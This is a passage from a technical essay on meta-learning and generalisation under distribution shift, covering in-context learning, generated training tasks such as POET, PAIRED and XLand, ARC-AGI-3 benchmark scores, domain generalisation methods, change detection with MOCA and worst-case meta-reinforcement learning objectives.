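A model that specialises in its training tasks can keep some of its general ability. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that removing memorised information from a Transformer's weights closed roughly half the gap to its best earlier performance on new regression tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found both specialised and general abilities in a single network trained to predict rolls of biased dice. For a familiar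 die, the network's internal state was a mixture of stored patterns, weighted approximately by Bayes' rule. For a new die, it used a nearly separate part of its internal state, which developed only when there were enough training dice.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a task-recognising circuit that can also generalise perfectly to new tasks if the network is large enough and its training diverse enough. This weakens the incentive argument's inference that a network that works by recognising tasks cannot deal with new ones.

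The experiments support the argument that training rewards only performance on the training tasks. Networks learned general rules as a by-product of lowering their loss on those tasks, and further optimisation often removed the rules because another solution fitted the tasks better. Getting closer to the Bayesian ideal for a fixed set of training tasks could therefore make a network worse on tasks outside the set.

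The general rules also have limits that further training on the same tasks would not remove. A network that never lost Laplace's rule would predict well for an urn with new proportions, but not for one whose draws alternate in colour.

Designers can try to keep a general rule by stopping training early. They can't use the training loss to decide when to stop, because it keeps falling while the rule fades, so they have to test the network on tasks outside the training set. Singh and colleagues found in their 2023 experiments that penalising large weights might make early stopping unnecessary, but they still needed their test with random labels to see whether the penalty worked. Such tests are easy to build for new regression weights or new labels, because the designer knows in advance what will change.

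## Widening the set of training tasks

In the regression experiments, researchers could say what share of the possible tasks a network had trained on. Nobody can do that for tasks in kitchens or on city streets, so developers usually make the training tasks as varied as they can and hope that later tasks will resemble them. Lehman and colleagues class this as anticipate-and-train, because somebody still has to decide what varies. But a broad distribution can cover many situations that its designers never considered individually, and broad training has produced agents that work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it.

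### Randomised simulators, generated worlds and designed tasks

The simplest method is to vary a simulator at random. A robot meant for real kitchens can practise in simulated ones where the friction of the floor, the weight of the pans and the lighting change with every run. If the real values lie within the ranges it practised on, the real kitchen is one more variation. Tobin and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

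A simulator with 20 settings and ten values for each can produce 10²⁰ different kitchens. Some may resemble a kitchen with a wet floor even if the designer never thought of water, because a wet floor behaves like one with low friction. But no combination of friction, weight and light can produce a cat that steals the fish.

In procedural generation, a program assembles tasks from parts such as room layouts, objects and goals. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D playground described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), makes each task by combining a game with a world and other players. A thousand games and a thousand worlds give a million tasks. However, many random combinations teach an agent little because they are trivial or far too hard.

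Automatic task design searches for tasks at the edge of the learner's ability. POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It repeatedly makes new courses by slightly changing existing ones, discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favors those least like the courses it already has. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. Each walker specializes in its own course, so POET is not itself meta-learning, but a meta-learner can train on tasks chosen in a similar way.

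PAIRED, a 2020 method by Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, finds the edge by comparing two agents. A third network designs environments such as mazes, and training rewards it for

regret = reward of the comparison agent − reward of the learner

If a maze is trivial, both agents might earn 0.9, so the regret is 0. It is also 0 if walls seal off the goal, because both agents earn nothing. If the comparison agent earns 0.8 and the learner 0.2, the regret is 0.6. The designing network therefore does best with mazes that the comparison agent can solve but the learner cannot. Once the learner masters them, the regret disappears and the network has to produce new ones.

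Such a search can find combinations that no person would have tried, but only among tasks the generator can express. If nobody has written code for a moving goal, the search will never produce a maze with one. Lehman, who worked on POET before he wrote about Knightian uncertainty, makes a similar point with his later co-authors. They grant that open-ended methods have led to impressive gains in agents' adaptability, but mostly within a fixed class of environments and on fairly short tasks.

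### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team combined generated worlds with automatic task selection on a very large scale. The team added rules to XLand about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent knows its goal, but the rules may be hidden. If they are, it has to try combinations to get a purple cube, and some of these use up objects it needs. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent's memory carries over to the next attempt, as in RL². The weights stay fixed after training.

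The extended XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. For its main single-agent experiment, the team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. A program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on those. It also regularly evaluated a new task from the pool and replaced the lowest-scoring task in the archive if the new one had higher estimated regret. The training tasks were mostly simple at first and became more complex as the agent improved, although the selection rule did not use complexity. In a separate comparison, agents trained with this kind of selection did much better than agents trained on random draws from the pool.

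The team tested the agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Its score improved on more than 80% of them when it had more than one attempt, so it was learning during the test. The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to both the agent and human players. The agent's median score rose at least as steeply as the human players' over the first few attempts, though the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end, the agent first experimented with different pairs. After finding the right one, it collected the objects more efficiently on later attempts.

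People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which the team describes as extremely rare in XLand. The generator could produce such tasks, so they were not strictly outside the training distribution. But a task can be in the distribution and still be too rare for the agent to learn anything useful about it.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, especially towards the bottom of the range of scores, and the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. But both pools came from the same generator as the test tasks, so the comparison shows only the effect of practising one distribution more thoroughly. We can't infer from it how the agent would cope with a kind of rule that the generator lacks. The hand-written tasks are a harder test because people chose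 them for their variety, but they too used only XLand's own objects, goals and rules.

### Learning methods that transfer to other data

A task generator limits an agent less if the agent learns a method of learning that also works on tasks from outside the generator. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested whether broad training can produce such a method. They started from one dataset, the handwritten digits of MNIST. They made each new task by drawing a set of random weights, using it to mix the pixels of every image, and shuffling the labels, so that all the 3s might count as 7s. A Transformer saw a series of these scrambled images with their new labels and had to predict the label of the next image without changing its own weights.

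The network memorised its training tasks when there were few of them, and learned to recognise which one it was seeing when there were more. It could learn new tasks once it had trained on at least 8,192, and it could then also learn from image collections it had never seen. The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples, for methods meta-trained on the digits and for ordinary gradient descent. Guessing would give 10%.

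| Method | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Colour photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

A network that had practised only on digits could therefore learn to classify clothing, and in a related test it did so as well as a network meta-trained on clothing. This counts against the view that such agents can only recognise tasks they have practised. But the method is weak on photographs, partly because it is so general. The scrambling destroys the arrangement of the pixels, so the network cannot learn that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network that had already learned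 this kind of specific knowledge from ordinary photographs.

Two other findings help explain when widening works. Across several network designs, the amount of memory a network had while reading the examples predicted its performance better than its number of weights. When all tasks were equally likely, training often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps. Using the same labelling for a fixed fraction of the training examples removed the delay, because it gave the network something easy to learn first. The Adaptive Agent's training also began with easier tasks, and longer memory improved its scores.

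In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) applied meta-learning to the learning rule itself. Reinforcement learning agents normally improve by reducing a loss that researchers define with equations. Here a second neural network, the meta-network, defined the loss. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned with this shared rule, and the outer loop adjusted the meta-network so that they learned better. The finished rule can train new agents in other environments. The inner loop is a whole training run, so adapting takes much longer than the Adaptive Agent's few attempts.

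The researchers first learned a rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari video games. It performed well on two collections of unseen environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these to the training set to produce Disco103 and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Performance on unseen environments improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex. Disco103 trained on more environments and harder ones, so comparing it with Disco57 cannot show how much the variety contributed. The rules also worked with screens and controls quite unlike those in training. This is better than earlier work might suggest, since Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a persistent gap between how well an earlier learned rule worked on its training environments and on new ones.

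### Diversity and similarity

Training on more tasks may help because the tasks are varied or because some of them happen to resemble the test tasks. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, tried to separate these explanations using earthquake recordings. Each task was to decide whether a five-second recording contained an earthquake or only noise. They made 243 tasks by combining three values for each of five simulator settings, and added real noise to the simulated signals. To measure how similar two tasks were, they trained a separate network on each and compared how the two networks represented the same data. They sorted the tasks into groups and held out 102 that were unlike the rest. Another 35 tasks used real earthquakes.

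The researchers compared two ways of drawing tasks for meta-training. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance, while diverse sampling gave every branch of the family tree the same weight, so that a large cluster of near-identical tasks no longer dominated. Diverse sampling did worse than uniform sampling on the held-out simulated tasks but better on the real earthquakes. In both cases, the method that put more weight on training tasks similar to the test did better.

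If 200 training tasks are of one type and 40 are of another, uniform sampling takes 83% of its samples from the larger type, while balanced sampling takes 50%. Balancing helps if the test tasks resemble the smaller type and hurts if they resemble the larger one. The theory for MAML by Fallah and colleagues supports much the same conclusion.

This does not contradict the results from XLand or the scrambled digits. Myren and colleagues changed how often each task came up but, as they acknowledge, did not vary the number of tasks. They also tested only two simplified relatives of MAML on fairly small networks. Adding tasks can introduce some that are closer to a future test, whereas reweighting a fixed set shifts training from some tasks to others. Their result does weaken the idea that variety is valuable in itself.

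It also gives little help with change that nobody foresaw. To choose training tasks similar to the test, a designer has to know roughly what the test will be. Without that knowledge, a designer can only spread the tasks widely and hope that some are similar to the test. This is sensible, but it did not always work on the real earthquakes. When plenty of data were available, training a new network from scratch on each real task worked better than either meta-learning or ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning.

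### ARC-AGI-3

The hardest public test of learning in unfamiliar situations is a collection of small computer games. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes how it built them as a successor to the grid puzzles that Lehman and colleagues cited. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

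The designers allowed only knowledge that people acquire without schooling, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested each new game for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is a rough version of the measure that Lehman and colleagues found missing, a way to tell when two situations differ in kind. However, it compares the games only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far they are from a model's training data.

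Scores depend on how efficiently a player finishes each level:

level score = (human number of actions / player's number of actions)²

The human action count comes from a fairly good performer among ten members of the public. The formula limits the credit for beating that count and gives later levels more weight. A player that finished every level with five times as many actions as the human, roughly the limit at which the test stops a run, would score 4%. The leading models scored 0.1% to 0.5% in March 2026, so they must have failed to finish most levels. The foundation says people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one.

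The Decoder reported that by the middle of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The next large jump came from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard set-up (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Simon Willison notes that the same model scored 99.9% with software adapted to it.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
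|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Middle of the year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Middle of the year | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A score of 99.9% means the model finished nearly every level and, in each game overall, was about as efficient as the human baseline or better. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level but needed about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched people on most games and failed on others.

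The adapted set-up seems to have improved the model's memory. According to the software company MindStudio, the two set-ups used in September differed in whether they kept the model's reasoning between turns and in how they shortened a long history. On the standard set-up, a model has to write anything it needs to remember in its reply. If this explains the gap in scores, it fits the finding by Kirsch and colleagues that memory strongly limits learning in context. It would also make the adapted score more impressive than one obtained with hints about the games. The foundation had earlier seen the effect of such hints when it hired researchers to build playing aids around three of the public games and then tried the aids on the others. With one aid, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

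### What the new scores change

OpenAI's o3 had just begun to solve the ARC puzzles when Lehman and colleagues cited them as evidence of fragility. It had trained on the public puzzles and scored 75.7% on the first version, or 87.5% with far more computation (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). GPT-5.6 later passed 90% on both the first version and the harder second one, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-6 Astra is also close to human level on ARC-AGI-3, at least on the adapted set-up, so the ARC series no longer supports a claim that current models cannot acquire unfamiliar skills.

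The way the models play is further evidence that they learn during the game. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model built its own tools and recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact algebraic notation. An agent that only had to recognise a stored game would have little use for such notes.

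The argument about incentives still holds, because it never depended on ARC and because we cannot tell from a high score what produced it. The timing also partly supports Lehman and colleagues. The higher scores came from new models that developers trained after the test was public, not from further learning by the models that failed in March. A system in use when the world changes is in the same position as the March models, and what matters is how well it performs when it first encounters the change.

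AI systems have done badly when they first encountered this test, but that is weak evidence about how they handle new situations in general. The foundation designs each version to measure what current systems still lack, so low initial scores partly result from its choice of tasks, whereas most new situations are not selected for being difficult for AI.

The private games are only partly unforeseen. Developers could not have listed their mechanics, which deliberately differ from those of the 25 public games. In that respect, the games are better evidence than the Adaptive Agent's test tasks, which came from the same generator as its training tasks. But since March any developer has been able to foresee the type of problem: a turn-based puzzle on a coloured grid with hidden rules, a reachable goal and a known stock of basic principles. The game's state also changes only in response to the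 player's actions, and mistakes do little more than lower the score. A hospital whose patients suddenly have a new disease cannot count on any of these conditions.

A model that can work out hidden rules may well cope better with some real surprises, since experimenting, keeping notes and revising a theory help with many of them. The scores support this idea but don't test it directly. A more direct test would break one of the regularities that all the games share, for example by changing the goal halfway through a level without any signal.

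Training on similar games makes the scores harder to interpret. The foundation describes how a developer could beat the earlier puzzles by having a model generate and solve new ones, checking the answers automatically, and training on the successful reasoning, with the whole process repeated millions of times. The training puzzles would then cover the possibilities so densely that a private puzzle would nearly always resemble some of them, and the model would have to adapt very little. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. It reports as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

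The same could happen with ARC-AGI-3. The foundation keeps specially built playing aids off its official leaderboard and lists training on many lookalike games as another kind of overfitting. But it tests models through an ordinary interface, where it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on lookalike games. If a developer did train on such games, the high scores would show that widening the task distribution works very well once someone knows which direction to widen it in. They would be evidence of how well a model handles new tasks from a distribution it has practised on, and much weaker evidence of how it handles kinds of change that nobody had described.

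One way to settle such questions is to control what a model is trained on. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that the overlap between a large model's training data and its tests is often hard to measure, and proposes meta-training on several small collections, each from a single field. Researchers can then be confident which tasks are new to the model, but they give up much of the breadth that makes the largest models capable.

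## Simulating shift during meta-training

A designer can build shift into meta-training rather than rely on a broad set of tasks to prepare the learner for it. The designer can score the learner on data that differ from what it has just learned from, or change the task partway through an episode. Either way, the learner lowers its loss by coping with the change, so training directly rewards that ability, but only for the kinds of shift that the designer simulates.

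### Held-out domains

Photographs and sketches of animals are two domains. A classifier has to name the same animals in both, but the images look very different. In domain generalisation, a system trains on several domains and must then work in a new one without any examples from it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, adapted MAML to this problem. Their method, MLDG, repeats four steps:

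1. Split the training domains, for example by setting the paintings aside and keeping the photographs and cartoons.
2. Take a trial gradient step on the photographs and cartoons.
3. Measure the loss of the updated weights on the paintings.
4. Go back to the original weights and adjust them to lower both this loss and the loss on the photographs and cartoons.

Write F for the loss on the practice domains, G for the loss on the domain set aside, and α for the size of the trial step. MLDG then minimises

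F(θ) + β·G(θ − α∇F(θ)) ≈ F(θ) + β·G(θ) − αβ·(∇F · ∇G)

where β sets how much the held-out domain counts. The approximation holds for small steps. Its last term rewards weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose a network has one weight for shape and one for colour, and its gradient is (1, 2) on photographs and (1, −2) on paintings. A step that improves the shape weight helps in both domains, but a step that improves the colour weight for photographs makes it worse for paintings. The product of the gradients is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, which raises the objective. If colour had no effect on either loss, the product would be 1, which lowers it. MLDG therefore favours solutions where learning from one domain also helps in the other.

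The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) describes MLDG as a version of MAML that transfers knowledge across domains instead of tasks. But MLDG takes the trial step only during training. The trained network must work in a new domain without adapting to it.

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training on the three styles pooled. Setting α to zero, which removes the trial step, reduced accuracy to 67.9%, so most of the gain came from simulating the shift.

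They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using six of nine pole lengths. On the other three lengths, MLDG agents kept the pole up for an average of 165 steps out of 200. Agents trained on the pooled lengths averaged 97, although their results varied widely. This shift is mild, because Li and colleagues chose the held-out lengths at random and most would lie between two training lengths.

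### Adapting without labels

A system that adapts in use needs some information about its new domain. Labels are often unavailable, but unlabelled inputs arrive anyway. Someone who starts using a handwriting recogniser, for example, usually writes whole sentences and not one isolated letter. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, trained networks to use this information. Each round of training has four steps:

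1. Pick one writer from the training data.
2. Draw a batch of that writer's characters and hide the labels.
3. Let the network adapt to the unlabelled batch.
4. Score the adapted network against the labels, and adjust its weights to improve the score.

Once deployed, the network adapts to a new writer's characters in the same way, but without needing labels. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this approach as simulating both the shift and the adaptation during training.

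In one version, a small extra network turns each character into a list of numbers. The average of these lists describes the writer's style, and the main classifier receives it as an additional input. One character in the data could be a "2" or an "a". The network wrongly classified it as a "2" when given only two characters by the same writer, but correctly classified it as an "a" when given 50, including other examples of both.

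On writers held out of training, this version raised average accuracy from about 80% to about 86%. The same design reached only about 81.5% when its training batches mixed characters from different writers, so most of the gain depended on training that switched from writer to writer. Gains were smaller on photographs damaged by fog, blur or noise. Most kinds of damage in the test were absent from training. On these photographs, a version that rescales the network's internal signals to suit the current batch was 1.5 points more accurate than the same rescaling without meta-training.

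All these versions depend on the inputs revealing something about the right answers. If two people draw identical shapes but mean different letters by them, the network cannot work out which person it is dealing with, however much unlabelled writing it sees. In theory, Zhang and colleagues expect good performance when new groups come from the same distribution as the training groups. For this network, an unfamiliar writer is a new task from a known distribution, although the same writer would be a distribution shift for an ordinary classifier. The test on damaged photographs went somewhat further than that theory.

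### The comparison with ordinary training

These gains looked less impressive once researchers improved the ordinary methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and compared 14 algorithms on seven image collections, including MLDG and Adaptive Risk Minimization. The researchers trained 58,000 networks, giving every algorithm the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings. No algorithm beat ordinary training on the pooled domains by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

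In an earlier version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reported an average of 66.8% for MLDG and 67.0% for ordinary training. On PACS, the scores were 84.8% and 85.7%. Ordinary training had gained about 18 points since the original MLDG experiments, and MLDG's lead had disappeared. The researchers suspect the improvement came from larger networks, more varied versions of the training images and careful tuning, none of which simulates a change of domain.

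Choosing a method's settings raises the same problem as choosing its training tasks. A designer who holds out each training domain in turn, and keeps the settings that do best on the held-out domains, assumes that old and new domains come from a single distribution over domains. In DomainBed, this procedure did worse overall than validating on unseen images from the training domains. When settings were chosen by holding out domains, MLDG averaged 64.2% accuracy and ordinary training 63.8%. Most of the drop came from a collection of coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label differs across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method in the field relies on an assumption about what stays the same across domains, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

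The coloured digits were also where adaptation helped most. According to Zhang and colleagues, Adaptive Risk Minimization clearly beat ordinary training on them. A network that ignores colour loses useful information, while one that relies on it in a fixed way fails when the relation between colour and digit changes. An adaptive network can estimate from a whole batch which digits tend to have which colour, and adjust how it uses colour.

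Zhang and colleagues object that most of DomainBed does not suit their method, because its datasets have three to six domains, whereas their own tests have tens or hundreds of groups. The objection is reasonable because a meta-learner treats each domain as a single example of how the world can differ. PACS leaves three domains for training, so a method that sets one aside at a time can simulate only three shifts. A network can easily learn to handle those three without learning anything useful about a fourth.

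More recent work has improved ordinary training. The preprint of *ERM++* (2023) repeats DomainBed's finding that ordinary training outperforms most earlier work on domain generalisation. In the published version, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that each of their refinements raised accuracy, in some cases by more than 2%. MLDG and the original form of Adaptive Risk Minimization are now mainly of historical interest for classifying images from a new domain. Training on simulated change has held up better in prediction over time, where a learner has to adapt.

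### Hidden changes within a sequence

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on sequences of coin flips in which the coin changes. Each sequence has 256 flips, divided into segments, and each segment uses a new coin with its own bias. The network receives only the flips, with no marker of where the coin changes.

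Laplace's rule does badly on such sequences. Suppose one coin lands heads 90 times in 100 flips, and then a second coin lands heads twice in 20. Counting all the flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 93/122, or 76%. If it restarted its count at the switch, it would give 3/22, or 14%. But restarting when the coin has not changed throws away good evidence. The best possible predictor is a Bayesian mixture over every way of placing the switches. There are 2²⁵⁵ ways to place switches in 256 flips, but some algorithms avoid going through them one by one.

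The prior over these placements depends on the rule that generates the switches. Genewein and colleagues used four:

- **Regular:** all segments have the same length.
- **Uniform:** each segment's length is a random number between 1 and 256, with all lengths equally likely.
- **Halving:** the coin changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability ½. If it does, each half may change at its own midpoint with probability ½, and so on.
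- **Fading:** a coin that has lasted L flips changes with probability 1/(2L), so a switch becomes less likely the longer the coin has been in use.

Exact optimal algorithms exist for halving and fading, so the researchers could compare trained networks with the best possible predictions. They trained each of five network designs, including a Transformer and several recurrent networks, ten times. They measured regret, which here is the total log loss minus that of a predictor given every switch and every bias.

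The best run of almost every design came very close to the optimum on the switching rule used in training. The simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on halving. With fading, every run of every design matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. With regular switches, the networks quite reliably learned when the next switch was due and did as well as a predictor that was given this information. No exact algorithm was available for uniform lengths, but the networks trained on them beat the algorithm designed for fading. Meta-learning is useful here for the reason Binz and colleagues gave, which is that it needs samples of the changing process but no formula for it.

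However, the networks had learned the rule they were trained on and were no longer guaranteed to predict well under another. When Genewein and colleagues trained networks on halving and tested them on uniform lengths, the networks did slightly better than the exact algorithm for halving. The networks that had imitated that algorithm most closely seemed to do worst under the new rule. In experiments on small regression models, a closer fit to the training tasks also made a network worse on other tasks.

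Applied to the prior probability of the actual pattern of switches, the bound on a mixture's excess loss gives an idea of how much the switching rule matters. The table gives the limits for 1,000 flips, compared with a predictor that knows where the switches are:

| Rule the predictor expects | The coin never changes | The coin changes every 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| A switch after every 20 flips | No limit | 0 bits |
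| A switch with probability 1/10 after each flip | 152 bits | 307 bits |
| Fading | 6 bits | 409 bits |

Expecting regular switches is ideal when they happen but carries no guarantee otherwise. Assuming fading works very well in a stable world but poorly in one that changes often. None of these rules is best in general, so the designer has to know something about how the world changes.

Genewein and colleagues also tested networks trained on 256 flips on sequences of up to 4,096. Performance got worse with length but did not collapse, and two of the recurrent designs held up best. In one example, a recurrent network received 512 flips from a single coin. It performed worst around flips 128 and 384, because 128 was the likeliest place for a switch in its training sequences and 384 is a multiple of it. The test changes both the length of the sequence and the likely switching points, since under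 halving the second depends on the first. Even so, a network that had learned to detect change in general would not have done worse at flips tied to the switching points in its training.

### Detecting that the task has changed

The networks in these experiments had to learn to detect a switch. Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, instead added a component that detects switches explicitly. Their method, MOCA, is meant for data such as a robot's sensor readings, where conditions change at unmarked times. Training and test data both arrive as continuous streams, not divided into tasks.

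MOCA keeps a belief about how long the current task has lasted. For each possible duration, it also keeps a copy of a meta-learner that has adapted only to the data from that period. When a new observation arrives, MOCA does the following:

1. It averages the copies' predictions, weighting each by the belief in its duration.
2. Once it sees the right answer, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, in favour of the copies that predicted the answer well.
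3. It allows for a switch before the next observation. With a fixed probability λ the duration returns to zero, and otherwise it grows by one.

In a coin example, let each copy use Laplace's rule and let λ be 0.1. A coin has landed heads eight times in a row. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the eight flips certainly came from one coin. Now the flips start coming up tails:

| Tails since the eight heads | Belief that the coin has changed | Chance of tails next | Same chance under Laplace's rule alone |
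|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% | 18% |
| 2 | 74% | 59% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 71% | 31% |

After three tails, the method has almost stopped using the old evidence. It assigns a probability to a switch instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Because that probability changes smoothly, gradient descent can train the meta-learner through the detector, so that the two work well together.

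Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with meta-learners that always adapted to the last 5, 10 or 50 observations. On sine waves that changed without warning, MOCA did much better and came close to a version that was given the time of every change. It usually detected a new wave after one observation. It also predicted the movements of professional basketball players more accurately, and the changes it detected seemed to match changes in what a player was trying to do. In a decision problem where few observations revealed whether the rewards had changed, MOCA beat the other meta-learners only when changes were rare.

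MOCA assumes that each new task is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the previous task carries no information about the next. Harrison and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption and letting tasks follow one another according to some dynamics. They cite a 2018 paper by Maruan Al-Shedivat and colleagues on continuous adaptation in competitive environments, where opponents change between rounds. For example, a goalkeeper who dives left and lets in a goal on the right may lean to the right next time. An agent that practises against many such goalkeepers can learn to expect this and shoot left. It would be well prepared for a new goalkeeper who adjusts in the same way, but not for one who has worked out what it expects.

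### A fixed rule of change

All these designs let something change that ordinary training holds still, and each of them depends on something else that does not change:

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLDG | The domain, such as photographs or sketches | The set of labels, and the features that work in every domain |
| Adaptive Risk Minimization | The writer or other group | The source of new groups, and what a batch of inputs reveals about its labels |
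| Genewein and colleagues | The coins and the times when they change | The rule that places the switches, and the distribution of biases |
| MOCA | The task, at unmarked times | The probability of a switch, and the distribution of new tasks |
| Training against changing opponents | The opponent, between rounds | The way opponents change |

Genewein and colleagues treat an entire sequence of 256 flips, including all its switches, as one task. The coins change within a task, but they do so according to a fixed rule, so the distribution that produces the tasks stays the same. The result that the ideal network is a Bayesian mixture of its training tasks therefore still applies.

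A designer can randomise the rule as well. Wang and colleagues did this in a simple form by mixing fast-changing and slow-changing odds. Preparing for several rules can add little to a predictor's loss. A predictor that starts with ten possible switching rates, all equally likely, loses at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with one that is given the correct rate. This is a small loss for a large gain in flexibility, even though the ten rates are themselves a fixed list. A system that allows for change at an unknown rate is much better prepared for a changing world than one that assumes no change. But the list contains only rates, so if a machine that alternates heads and tails replaces the coins, a learner with all ten rates will still treat the results as coming from changing coins, because it has no other way to explain them.

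Meta-training on the wrong kind of shift could even make a system worse than one that never adapts. For example, a sepsis alarm trained by Adaptive Risk Minimization on pre-2020 records from many hospitals might learn that sepsis is more common in hospitals where many patients have a fever and are breathing fast, and lower its alert threshold there. In the spring of 2020, patients with COVID-19 would have shown the same signs. Without labels to correct it, the alarm could have responded by sounding more often, even though many of those patients did not have sepsis. A fixed alarm would have misclassified the same patients, but their number would not have made it more sensitive.

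## Objectives designed for a shifted task distribution

A designer who simulates shift usually still trains for a low average loss over the simulated tasks. Other researchers change the objective. Some train for the least favourable task distribution within a certain range. Others train an agent to act cautiously around anything unfamiliar, or base its learning on causes they expect to stay the same. These methods need a less detailed description of the coming change than a simulator does, but the designer still has to specify something about it in advance.

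### The worst case within a radius

Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over training tasks with a worst case:

min_π max_q (average regret of π on tasks from q), where D(p, q) ≤ ε

Here π is the agent's policy and p is the training task distribution. Regret on a task is the best reward any policy could earn there minus the agent's reward, and D measures the distance between two task distributions. The formula describes a game in which an adversary picks the distribution q within a radius ε of p that is worst for the agent, and the goal of training is to find the policy that does best against it. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary objective.

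A simplified search problem from the same paper lets us calculate the downside of this protection. Suppose a robot has to find an object in one of 100 rooms. In training, the object is in one of ten usual rooms 99% of the time and in one of the other 90 the remaining 1%. The robot visits one room per attempt, picking it at random with probabilities learned in training. If it picks the right room with probability d, the search takes 1/d attempts on average. With total variation as the distance, a radius of 0.3 lets the adversary move another 30% of the probability to the other 90 rooms.

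| Radius used in training | Attempts, usual room | Attempts, other room | Average if nothing changes | Average after a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 389 | 17 | 129 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 135 | 31 | 63 |
| Large enough for any shift | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training for the right radius halves the search time after the shift but nearly doubles it if no shift occurs. Training for every possible shift makes the robot slower than it needs to be in both cases. The ordinary objective performs worst when the object is never in the other rooms during training, because the robot then gains nothing by visiting them and may never find an object placed there later.

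The right radius isn't known in advance, so Ajay and colleagues train a separate policy for each of several radii. Their method, DiAMetR, then runs a bandit algorithm for 250 rounds in the new conditions, trying the policies on new tasks and increasingly using those that get the most reward. In their analysis, the extra regret from a wrong radius grows with the square root of the ratio between the assumed shift and the real one, so closely spaced radii keep it small.

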